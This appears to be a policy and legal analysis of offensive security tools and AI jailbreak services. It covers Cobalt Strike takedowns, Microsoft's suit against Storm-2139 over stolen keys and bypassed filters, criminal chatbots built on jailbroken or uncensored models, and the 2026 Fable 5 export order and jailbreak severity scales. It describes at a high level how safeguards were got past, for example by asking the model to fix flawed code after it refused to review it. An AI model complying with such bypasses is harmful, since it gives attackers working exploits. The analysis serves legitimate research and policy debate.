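Police joined the effort in June 2024, when the National Crime Agency and its partners acted against 690 illegal installations in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 were offline. The agencies took down some servers themselves and notified the companies hosting others that malware might be on their servers.

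Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, published as the campaign neared its second anniversary, says unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 per cent. It also says the average time between detecting a copy and removing it had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra did not explain how it counted, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its product is under control.

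According to ITPro, the 80 per cent refers to the number of copies seen each day. If criminals set up as many servers as before but each lasted one week instead of five, that number would fall by 80 per cent. Losing servers sooner would still be a nuisance to them, but the fall would not mean that four-fifths of them had stopped using Cobalt Strike.

Outside figures show a smaller change. Recorded Future found that Cobalt Strike's share of the command servers it tracks for offensive security tools fell from about two-thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025. The company attributed the drop partly to a "slight decline" in detections and partly to tracking more tools. Its count includes servers run by paying customers, and much of Fortra's reduction may have come before 2025. The two companies' figures therefore do not directly contradict each other, but they leave the size of the reduction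 uncertain.

There are also signs that attackers moved to other tools. Recorded Future reported that several rival tools gained share in 2025, including RedGuard, which rose from about 2 to 5 per cent. *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026), by Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, ranked a tool called Sliver above Cobalt Strike after Sliver rose by 58 per cent. The report's total count of command servers fell by 30 per cent, so attackers as a group did not replace every server they lost. But that total covers many kinds of malware, and there is no evidence linking its fall to the campaign against Cobalt Strike.

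Fortra could ask a court for help because criminals were using unlicensed copies of its tool, Cobalt Strike. Sliver is free and open source, so anyone may copy it, and its makers have no comparable claim. The police can still seize a Sliver server used for crime, but they cannot treat the copy of Sliver itself as illegal.

### After someone publishes an exploit

Most of the researchers who withdrew work because of these laws had published code for free rather than selling it or running a service. The case for restricting these researchers depends on how much attackers use published exploits.

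*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 flaws and found public exploit code for only 3,164, or about 4 per cent. For half of these, the code appeared within two days, so an authority that tried to review exploits one at a time would usually be too late. The study did not measure whether attacks followed.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) compared attacks on software flaws with and without public exploit code. Kenna sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, and it commissioned a research firm, the Cyentia Institute, to analyse data from nearly 500 organisations. Of almost 60,000 flaws from 2017 to 2020, attackers exploited 3.7 per cent, and only about a third of those had public exploit code. But the flaws with public code attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity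 as the other exploited flaws, and six times as many organisations detected attacks on them.

The analysts also found no support for some researchers' argument that releasing code before the patch, meaning the maker's fix, helps defenders by pressing companies to act and making attacks easier to detect. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the code came out first, against 53 days when the patch did. When the code came first, the signatures that security products use to recognise an attack also tended to arrive later, and attacks came an average of 98 days earlier.

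Kenna concluded that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders. It said it had ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks, but it had tested only two, faster patching and faster detection. It measured the 98 days from the patch's release, so a patch that was late for any reason would make the attacks look early even if the published code had no effect on them.

A more basic problem is that published code and attacks can have a common cause. A flaw that is easy to exploit and affects millions of computers attracts both researchers and criminals, and each group may write its own exploit. Researchers also publish code for flaws already under attack, so that defenders can check whether they are vulnerable. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* followed 473 exploited flaws from 2019 and found that events such as the release of public code and the first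 known attack happened in more than 100 orders. In one of the ten most common orders, public code appeared only after the first known attack. In such cases the code cannot have started the attacks, although it may have helped them spread.

The summary of the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* calls published code "one of the clearest signals" that a flaw will be widely attacked. Companies can use that signal to decide what to fix first, but it doesn't show that publication causes attacks. Testing that would require comparing very similar flaws with and without public code, and nobody seems to have done this convincingly. Publication probably has some effect, since a working exploit saves an attacker time, but the size of that effect is unknown.

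All these figures also predate AI models that can write working exploits. On the campaign website Zero Day Clock, Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig argues that AI improves fastest at tasks where its work is easy to check. He says this favours attackers, presumably because they can see at once whether an exploit works. The security specialist Bruce Schneier replies in effect that defence is speeding up too. These are opinions rather than measurements, but if a model can write an exploit from a patch or a description of the flaw, withholding one researcher's code will delay attackers less than it did in 2020.

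### The dispute over free tools

Security professionals have argued for years about whether their colleagues should give offensive tools away. Critics say that a free, well-maintained tool saves criminals the work of writing their own and lets less skilled ones carry out attacks they could not otherwise manage. They also object that the tool's author gets credit for work that harms other people. Kenna's analysts similarly suggest that publishing exploits at all may help attackers more than defenders.

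Supporters of publishing these tools answer that serious criminals already have them, and that a restriction would mainly take them from testers who cannot afford commercial products. The Interior Department's inspector general, for example, cracked thousands of passwords with open-source software. Kenna's results do not refute this argument, because they show that early exploits did not speed up patching but do not measure how many weaknesses would have gone unfound if testers had not had published code.

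Defenders can also download a free tool and learn to detect it, which is harder when a tool's maker controls who may have it. Critics quoted in Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) said many security vendors felt unable to defend against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike because of its maker's policies. Restricting a tool to approved buyers can therefore leave some defenders without it while criminals use cracked copies.

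The two sides disagree mainly about what criminals would do without the free tool. Criminals' growing use of Sliver shows that they will use a free tool when one is available, but not what they would have used without it. Some would probably have bought or written a substitute, and the least skilled might have given up.

### Why services are easier to disrupt than code

The measurable reductions all came from disrupting something attackers had to keep using. A booter needs a domain name, servers, advertising and a way to take payment, which usually come from legitimate companies that can withdraw them. Collier and colleagues cite research on vDOS, a booter that reportedly earned more than $600,000 in two years. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin. Services that resell jailbroken AI access have some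 of the same weak points.

Sellers are vulnerable for the same reason, but the evidence favours closing their businesses over punishing them to deter others. An arrest does at least stop the same person from reopening the next day. Even then, the gains last only weeks or months, so the police have to keep intervening. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) likewise found that law enforcement often had only a temporary impact.

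Published code needs none of this support, because a downloaded exploit still works after its author deletes the original, and others can post copies. There is no good evidence that banning the publication of exploits would reduce attacks. The evidence better supports delaying publication until a patch exists and organisations have had time to install it. Kenna recommended this to researchers and praised Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, for adding 30 days before it releases full details. No law required Google to make that change.

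## Jailbreak tools under existing computer crime law

Criminals can already rent AI models that answer requests the big companies' models refuse. Some sellers resell access to a well-known company's model together with a jailbreak, while others run an open-weight model that does not refuse. By the end of 2025 the market had consolidated around the resellers, according to Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*. This difference matters legally because computer crime statutes protect other people's computers, and only the resellers need to use an AI company's computers.

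### What criminals can buy

Kriminal is a subscription chatbot on the open web that promises "No filters, no guardrails". It has a free plan and paid plans from $12.99 to $99 a month. The seller denied on a cybercrime network that Kriminal was a jailbreak of another company's model. But in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, the security company ThreatDown reports that the website's code named xAI's Grok as the main model. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok when the researchers asked, which is weak evidence on its own but matches the code.

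The code also lists Anthropic's Claude. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd says this finding is less certain because the chatbot did not confirm it and the code does not show how Kriminal obtained access. Kriminal claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If those figures are true, the average user has sent about eight messages, which looks more like curiosity than sustained criminal use.

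On 31 March 2026, a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim posted a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude. By 21 June, Trim was promoting AI Pentest Checker, which scans websites for weaknesses using jailbroken Claude, an open-weight Chinese model and 14 ordinary security tools. Researchers at Cato Networks studied the posts, according to *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026). Trim claimed to have bought a Claude access key from a grey-market reseller for $4, and offered the first 50 testers free access. The product's name suggests it is meant for penetration testers, who could presumably use it lawfully with a client's permission.

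In August 2026, a seller on a hacking forum advertised Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The advertisement listed prices of $35 to $75 a month, but the seller's website charged $22 to $47.14. The seller claimed the model was proprietary, but the security company Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was built on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a program to control someone else's computer remotely, it supplied the code, which Sophos did not run.

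These reports come from companies that sell protection against cybercrime, and they are better evidence of what is for sale than of how much harm it does. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work and have been slower than expected to adopt fully autonomous hacking systems. By October, however, another security company, Bitsight, had found an autonomous hacking tool on criminal forums that ran on stolen AI access keys (Pogorelec, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, 2026). The best-documented lawsuit over a jailbreak service also centres on stolen keys.

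### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

An API key is a string of characters that a customer's program sends to an online service to prove it has access. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered people using its customers' keys to make prohibited images through its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. That December it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. Almost everything public about the case comes from Microsoft, and there seems to have been no trial to test its allegations.

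According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group's service had two main parts. A program called de3u gave users a simple screen for requesting pictures from DALL-E, an OpenAI image model. A relay server passed the requests to Microsoft with stolen keys, so users needed neither a key nor any programming skill. Microsoft says de3u also had features that helped the group find ways around Microsoft's content filters. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent.

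In February 2025 Microsoft named four people as suppliers: Arian Yadegarnia in Iran, Alan Krysiak in Britain, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. It also accused an unnamed person in Austria of running part of the infrastructure. It dropped its claims against someone in Illinois because a civil case might have complicated a criminal one, but it kept the right to sue again.

The other seven defendants were users. Four had allegedly made the celebrity images. The remaining three, who appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, did not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Microsoft sued them anyway for using its service without authorisation.

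The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft has often used civil suits in this way against malware. According to Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*, such cases begin with the company's own information about the domain names and internet addresses that criminals use.

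After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group began blaming one another, and some published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. The company also said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

The case seems not to have reached a final judgment by late 2026. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, reports the seizure but no damages, arrests or convictions. It does mention arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt after two other cases, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned similar results in this case.

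### Stolen keys and bypassed filters

Microsoft made seven claims, but bypassing safeguards was essential to none of them.

| Claim | Main allegation | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants entered Microsoft's computers without authorisation, causing damage and loss | Stolen keys |
| Copyright law, circumvention | They got past the key system and the content filters | Stolen keys and bypassed filters |
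| Copyright law, trafficking | They supplied tools designed mainly for circumvention | Stolen keys, and perhaps bypassed filters |
| Trademark law | Their images carried Microsoft's trademark in hidden data | Neither |
| Racketeering law | They committed wire fraud and misused customers' credentials | Stolen keys |
| Trespass, under Virginia law | They burdened Microsoft's computers without authorisation | Stolen keys |
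| Interference with contracts, under Virginia law | They used up money in customers' accounts | Stolen keys |

Microsoft could therefore have brought most of the same claims against people who used stolen keys to generate harmless images, such as landscapes. In effect, it brought those claims against the users in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark.

Only the copyright claims directly involve the filters. Microsoft argued that its Azure software was the protected work, and that bypassing the filters gave the defendants access to parts of it they could not otherwise have reached. This argument was open to challenge because, two months before the suit, the Register of Copyrights had concluded that such filters do not effectively control access to a copyrighted work.

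Even using stolen keys may not count as circumvention under copyright law, since most courts have not treated the use of valid credentials that way. Microsoft also had an answer to this, alleging that the group's software altered requests to imitate genuine ones. No court seems to have ruled on either argument. Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations under each copyright claim, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

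The case would be much less useful against Kriminal, which ThreatDown says pays AI companies for the answers it resells. Microsoft relied on a part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that covers only access "without authorization", and a customer with a valid account has authorisation. A company suing such a customer, or a prosecutor charging one, would have to use another part of the Act, which also covers people who exceed their authorised access.

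### Whether a paying user exceeds authorised access

Under the Act, a person exceeds authorised access if they use permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information in it that they are "not entitled" to obtain or alter. The Supreme Court interpreted this definition in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work.

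The Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three. It held that people exceed authorised access when they enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they use information they are allowed to access for a forbidden purpose. The majority described this as a question of whether the gates are up or down. Van Buren was allowed to access the licence plate records, so the gate was up and he had not violated the Act, even if his reason was improper.

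This is difficult to apply to a jailbreak. Suppose a customer uses prompts to get a chatbot to produce malware that its safeguards should have blocked. The company could argue that the safeguards are a closed gate around one class of answers. The customer could reply that there is no separate area to enter, because the model they paid to use produces both the permitted and the forbidden answers. The definition also concerns information "in the computer", and the malware did not exist until the model produced it. The company might answer that the model's parameters already contained the necessary knowledge, but the customer never obtains the parameters.

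The Court expressly left open whether a gate has to be technical or can also be a rule in a contract or policy. If a contract is enough, a company could argue that its ban on jailbreaking closes the gate. That argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the decision, because the majority worried that treating every breach of a computer-use policy as a crime would make criminals of millions of ordinary people, such as employees who read the news on a work computer.

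*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), by Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, finds that *Van Buren* does not clearly settle whether red teaming a language model violates the CFAA. For an ordinary jailbreak through the user's own account, the user seems to have the better argument against liability. The case for liability is stronger if the user extracts hidden instructions that the company had already written and wanted to keep secret. It is stronger still if someone tricks an AI system into revealing another customer's files, because those are plainly off limits.

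The Act also makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer, which includes impairing the integrity of a program or data. This is a weak basis for charging someone over a jailbreak, because a successful jailbreak usually leaves the model unchanged and the next customer gets the same refusals.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That helps red teamers, though it is less clear whether looking for harmful answers counts as looking for security flaws. Companies can still sue. A company suing over financial losses generally has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. That would be hard to attribute to one forbidden answer, but easier if the company had to investigate a large reseller.

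### What terms of use add

A user who has committed no crime may still have broken a contract. Microsoft's customer agreement, for example, forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" in its products. A company can enforce such a rule by closing the user's account.

Enforcing these terms in court is harder. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist with a law degree, and Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, questioned whether the terms are enforceable at all. Companies often present them as licences, but a licence normally grants permission to use something the company owns. Henderson and Lemley argued that copyright probably does not protect a model's parameters or most of its outputs, so there may be nothing to license. A company could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law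 might override a contract that tries to create similar rights. Henderson and Lemley also thought the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 1201 offered companies only limited help.

This argument is strongest against terms that stop customers from building competing models. Henderson and Lemley thought that bans on harmful use would fare somewhat better. They accepted that weak terms leave companies with fewer ways to prevent misuse. But they preferred that legislatures decide which uses of AI are unlawful, partly because private bans can deter honest research.

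At the time, they knew of no model developer that had sued for damages or a court order to enforce such terms. Companies have since become more willing to sue. xAI, for example, has sued people it accuses of evading Grok's blocks.

Contracts are also limited because they generally bind only people who agree to them. The people behind Storm-2139 allegedly used other customers' accounts, and Microsoft did not sue them for breach of contract. Someone who publishes a jailbreak prompt may have no account with the company. A person who downloads an open-weight model may have accepted a licence, but the developer cannot close an account to enforce it.

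### Jailbreaking under German and British law

Section 202c in Germany and section 3A in Britain ban tools for particular computer crimes. If jailbreaking is not one of those crimes, neither section covers a tool merely because it produces jailbreaks.

German law probably does not make an ordinary jailbreak a crime. Section 202a covers specially protected data meant for someone else. After the Modern Solution case, a user could not safely argue that a model's safeguards were too weak to count as special protection. A better defence is that the model writes its answer for the user, so it is hard to say the answer was meant for someone else. Extracting a model's hidden instructions is a harder case, as in the United States, because the company wrote them beforehand and did not intend users to read them.

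German law also punishes people who unlawfully alter data or seriously disrupt important data processing. A jailbreak entered in a chat window normally does neither, because it leaves the stored model unchanged and the service running. Using a stolen key, however, may amount to overcoming an access control under section 202a, and section 202c covers supplying security codes for that purpose.

British law is less favourable to users. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, running a program on someone else's computer counts as access, and the access is unauthorised if the person in charge has not consented to access "of the kind in question". An AI company could argue that it consents to ordinary prompts but not jailbreaks. The user could reply that both involve the same kind of access to the same model.

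Two older cases give each side some support. In the first, an American Express employee with permission to view some customers' accounts had viewed others, and the House of Lords held in 1999 that the permission did not extend to them. Unlike a model's answers, the accounts were separate, as in *Van Buren*. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server implicitly consents to receiving emails, but not to a flood of them intended to disrupt the system. By analogy, an AI company might consent to prompts in general but not to those designed to defeat its safeguards.

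*Lennon* concerned section 3 of the Act, which covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer or the operation of a program, even temporarily. A prosecutor could argue that getting past a filter impairs it. The defence could answer, using the Register of Copyrights' reasoning about filters, that the program kept running and failed to recognise the prompt. No British court seems to have decided the point. The defence's reading fits the wording better, but the prosecution's is plausible enough to worry a cautious publisher.

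None of this reasoning applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. They don't enter or impair an AI company's machine, so removing the model's refusals is not a computer crime in either country.

A supplier can be liable even if jailbreaking is lawful, because a customer may use the model's answer to break into a computer. Section 3A covers articles that someone will use to commit an offence under the Act or to assist in one. The code that Luciferus wrote for Sophos could be such an article. A jailbreak tool that mainly produces instructions for making drugs or weapons falls outside both tool bans, unless jailbreaking is itself an offence. The two sections therefore apply to jailbreak tools rather haphazardly, depending on what users ask for.

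### Four publishers under four laws

The table shows the likely result of four hypothetical cases under German, British and American computer crime law, and under the American ban on circumvention tools. In the first, a university releases a free library of automated jailbreak tests so that companies can check their chatbots. In the second, an anonymous hobbyist posts a collection of prompts without explaining what they are for. In the third, a reseller pays for access to a company's model, adds a jailbreak, and uses a criminal forum to advertise help with break-ins. In the fourth, a programmer removes the refusals from an open-weight language model and posts the model without advertising it.

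| Publisher | Germany, section 202c | Britain, section 3A | US computer crime law | US copyright law, section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University testing library | No, because its purpose is testing | Unlikely, but "likely" is undefined | No, because the university does not intend a crime | Probably not |
| Public prompt collection | Probably not, because prompts are hardly programs | Uncertain | Not without intent to help a crime | Probably not |
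| Service advertised to criminals | Possibly, if its purpose is to write tools for break-ins | Probably, if it supplies code for break-ins | Probably, if it knowingly helps with a particular crime | Arguable |
| Model with its refusals removed | Probably not, because it has many other uses | Uncertain | Not without intent to help a crime | Probably not |

The university is safe almost everywhere. Its main risk is that a British prosecutor might regard jailbreaking as unauthorised access, since the university must expect some people to use the library on models they have no permission to test. The prosecution guidance would help because, under it, wide legitimate use counts in a tool's favour. Written permission from a model's developer would protect tests of that developer's model but could not cover everyone who downloads the library.

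The hobbyist has less evidence of an innocent purpose. A paragraph of English is unlikely to count as a program or a security code under German law, but it can count as an article under British law. The outcome in Britain would depend on whether jailbreaking is an offence. If it is not, the outcome would depend on whether the hobbyist believed that someone was likely to use a prompt to prepare a break-in.

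The programmer who posts the altered model may well know that some of the thousands of people who download it will probably ask it for malware. But the model also writes fiction, translates and answers lawful security questions that the original refused. In Germany and the United States, these other uses make a criminal purpose or intention hard to prove. In Britain, the result could depend on the meaning of "likely", which is unsettled.

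The service advertised to criminals is the clearest target, but prosecutors would face an unfamiliar problem in proving intent. Sellers of hacking tools often revealed their intent by advising individual customers, but an AI service can give that advice automatically, and the seller may never read the conversations. Prosecutors would have to rely more on how the seller designed and advertised the service. Kriminal provided plenty of such evidence, including one assistant for "exploit research" and another for "identity construction".

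This service's advertising makes the copyright claim against it look stronger than it is, because marketing a tool for jailbreaking violates section 1201 only if jailbreaking is circumvention. If the seller had used stolen keys instead of paying, American prosecutors could charge the seller with fraud without proving what any customer asked the model to do.

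## The June 2026 export order and norms for disclosing jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak by restricting the AI model. The order, which lasted 18 days, did not affect the people who had bypassed the model's safeguards, and anyone remained free to describe how they had done it. AI companies had mostly not settled how people should report jailbreaks or how seriously others should take those reports, and the order drew attention to both questions.

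### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The shared model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against such use.

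Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon took its report to administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

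An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed at about 5.30 p.m.

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as applying to foreign nationals "wherever located", which included those inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both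 models down for everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Over the weekend Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. About 100 security professionals had signed it by Monday, including people from Nvidia, Adobe and Google. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reported that they argued Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. They also thought it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly.

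The government let Mythos 5 return to some American organisations on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. Lutnick attributed the decision partly to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His letter also listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. The law firm Spencer Fane objects in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for doing so and provided no appeal.

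### How serious the bypass was

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. But News Times reported that he gave no basis for concluding that the restrictions were necessary. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

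Anthropic answered that the bypass had not unlocked anything unique to Mythos. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. All eight models it tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, a foreign army could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

The officials may still have had reason to worry, because a method that worked on easy flaws might also have worked on harder ones, and they were deciding within a day. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that the bypass was minor, and no outsider seems to have repeated its tests and published the results. However, Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, had examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

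The main outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software. Anthropic asked her to review Amazon's report, and in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. By her account, the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

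She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. The first prediction was too strong, because Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The second was largely right, since the company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to a weaker model. Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos and so cannot avoid these blocks. Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests the classifier flags, so its effect on defensive work is hard to judge.

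Kahn reported that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it had first told Anthropic. The timing matters because a source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. That criticism is fair if Anthropic had had the report for days, but much less so if it first learned of the problem on Friday. Amazon would not discuss its contacts with the government. Sources also gave different accounts of what the government did before the release. One told Axios that the government had received several notices and had not objected, while another told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it.

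Politics may have played a part too. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Kahn also cites an unnamed source who suggested that hiring Moussouris made things worse, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

### Whether using a model is an export

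The Commerce Department relied on an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company in confidence that a particular export now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, yet it applied to nearly all foreigners. The rule on deemed exports applies only to a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the model's parameters or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

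The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay answers that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a programmer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. This argument seems persuasive for ordinary users, but not for employees who can handle the parameters directly.

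Members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the order's factual and technical basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A legal technology company had sued over the order on 23 June, a week before it ended, and no court seems to have decided whether it was lawful.

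### What the order means for someone who finds a jailbreak

Publishing a jailbreak method generally needs no export licence, so the order did not restrict publication of the bypass. Moussouris described the bypass on her company's website while the models were offline, and Fortune put it in a headline. Other models that could do the same work stayed available. The order therefore made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone, including its lawful users, while the method remained public.

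There seems to be no research on how this affected people who look for jailbreaks, but it changed the risks of reporting one. Before June, a researcher who reported a bypass might get it fixed, but risked having their account banned. Now the report might also lead to the shutdown of a model that the researcher and thousands of other defenders use. Some researchers will probably be more reluctant to report, especially if the flaw seems minor. A rival company, by contrast, may gain more by reporting a flaw to the government than to the developer. There is no evidence that Amazon had this motive, and as an investor it stood to lose from the shutdown.

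Developers also have mixed incentives. The threat of a shutdown gives them a strong reason to take reports seriously. Anthropic opened a public channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks soon after the episode. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, attribute this to outside pressure, since the company's programme for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons remained much more restrictive. But a company that fears a shutdown, or a lawsuit from victims of misuse, may prefer not to have a written record of a serious jailbreak. It may also consider a quick fix that blocks too much safer than arguing with officials.

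### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published an early draft of a scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

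- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- Breadth: on how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack does it work?
- Ease of weaponization: how much work and skill does it take to turn the method into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the method?

The sum of the four scores determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to tell the good ones from the bad.

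Assessors can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed an unknown flaw in very widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others. This rule stops a company from arguing down an embarrassing score after calculating it, but it helps less if the company scored the axes low to begin with.

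Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a free software component that a vast number of programs used. Two of the examples imagine a jailbroken model finding the flaw that month, when no other tool could. In the third, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain and the overall level fall to zero.

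This is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond, but a jailbreak can come to be rated harmless without anyone repairing the safeguard, because other models have caught up. Anthropic did not explain whether a company may then rescore an old jailbreak or whether the original floor still applies. The reasoning could also become circular if assessors count other companies' jailbroken models as available tools, since a method that defeated every company's safeguards might then score low for each of them.

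The discoverability axis gives the full score to a method that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Publication does increase the danger, but a company could use this axis to justify keeping a finding secret indefinitely, and a researcher who published would raise the official severity of their own discovery.

The scale might not have prevented the June dispute. Amazon's bypass would probably have been rated CJS-0 based on Anthropic's test results, but officials who believed it gave access to Mythos-level abilities would have scored the capability gain much higher. A common scale would at least have shown them that the capability gain was what needed testing.

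Scoring also requires agreement about what the safeguards should block. Anthropic divides cyber requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses, and benign uses. It intends to block high-risk dual uses such as penetration testing until it can better identify legitimate users. Extracting Claude's hidden instructions is one of the stronger cases for liability under American law, but Anthropic does not regard it as a cybersecurity risk and publishes those instructions itself.

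### The CNAS alternative

Hayum's proposal for CNAS, published four days before the order ended, also has four axes, but he designed them to help the government choose a response. They are not limited to cyberattacks, and he gives no formula for combining them.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the jailbreak provides? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
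| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How hard is it to turn into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it keep working during long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

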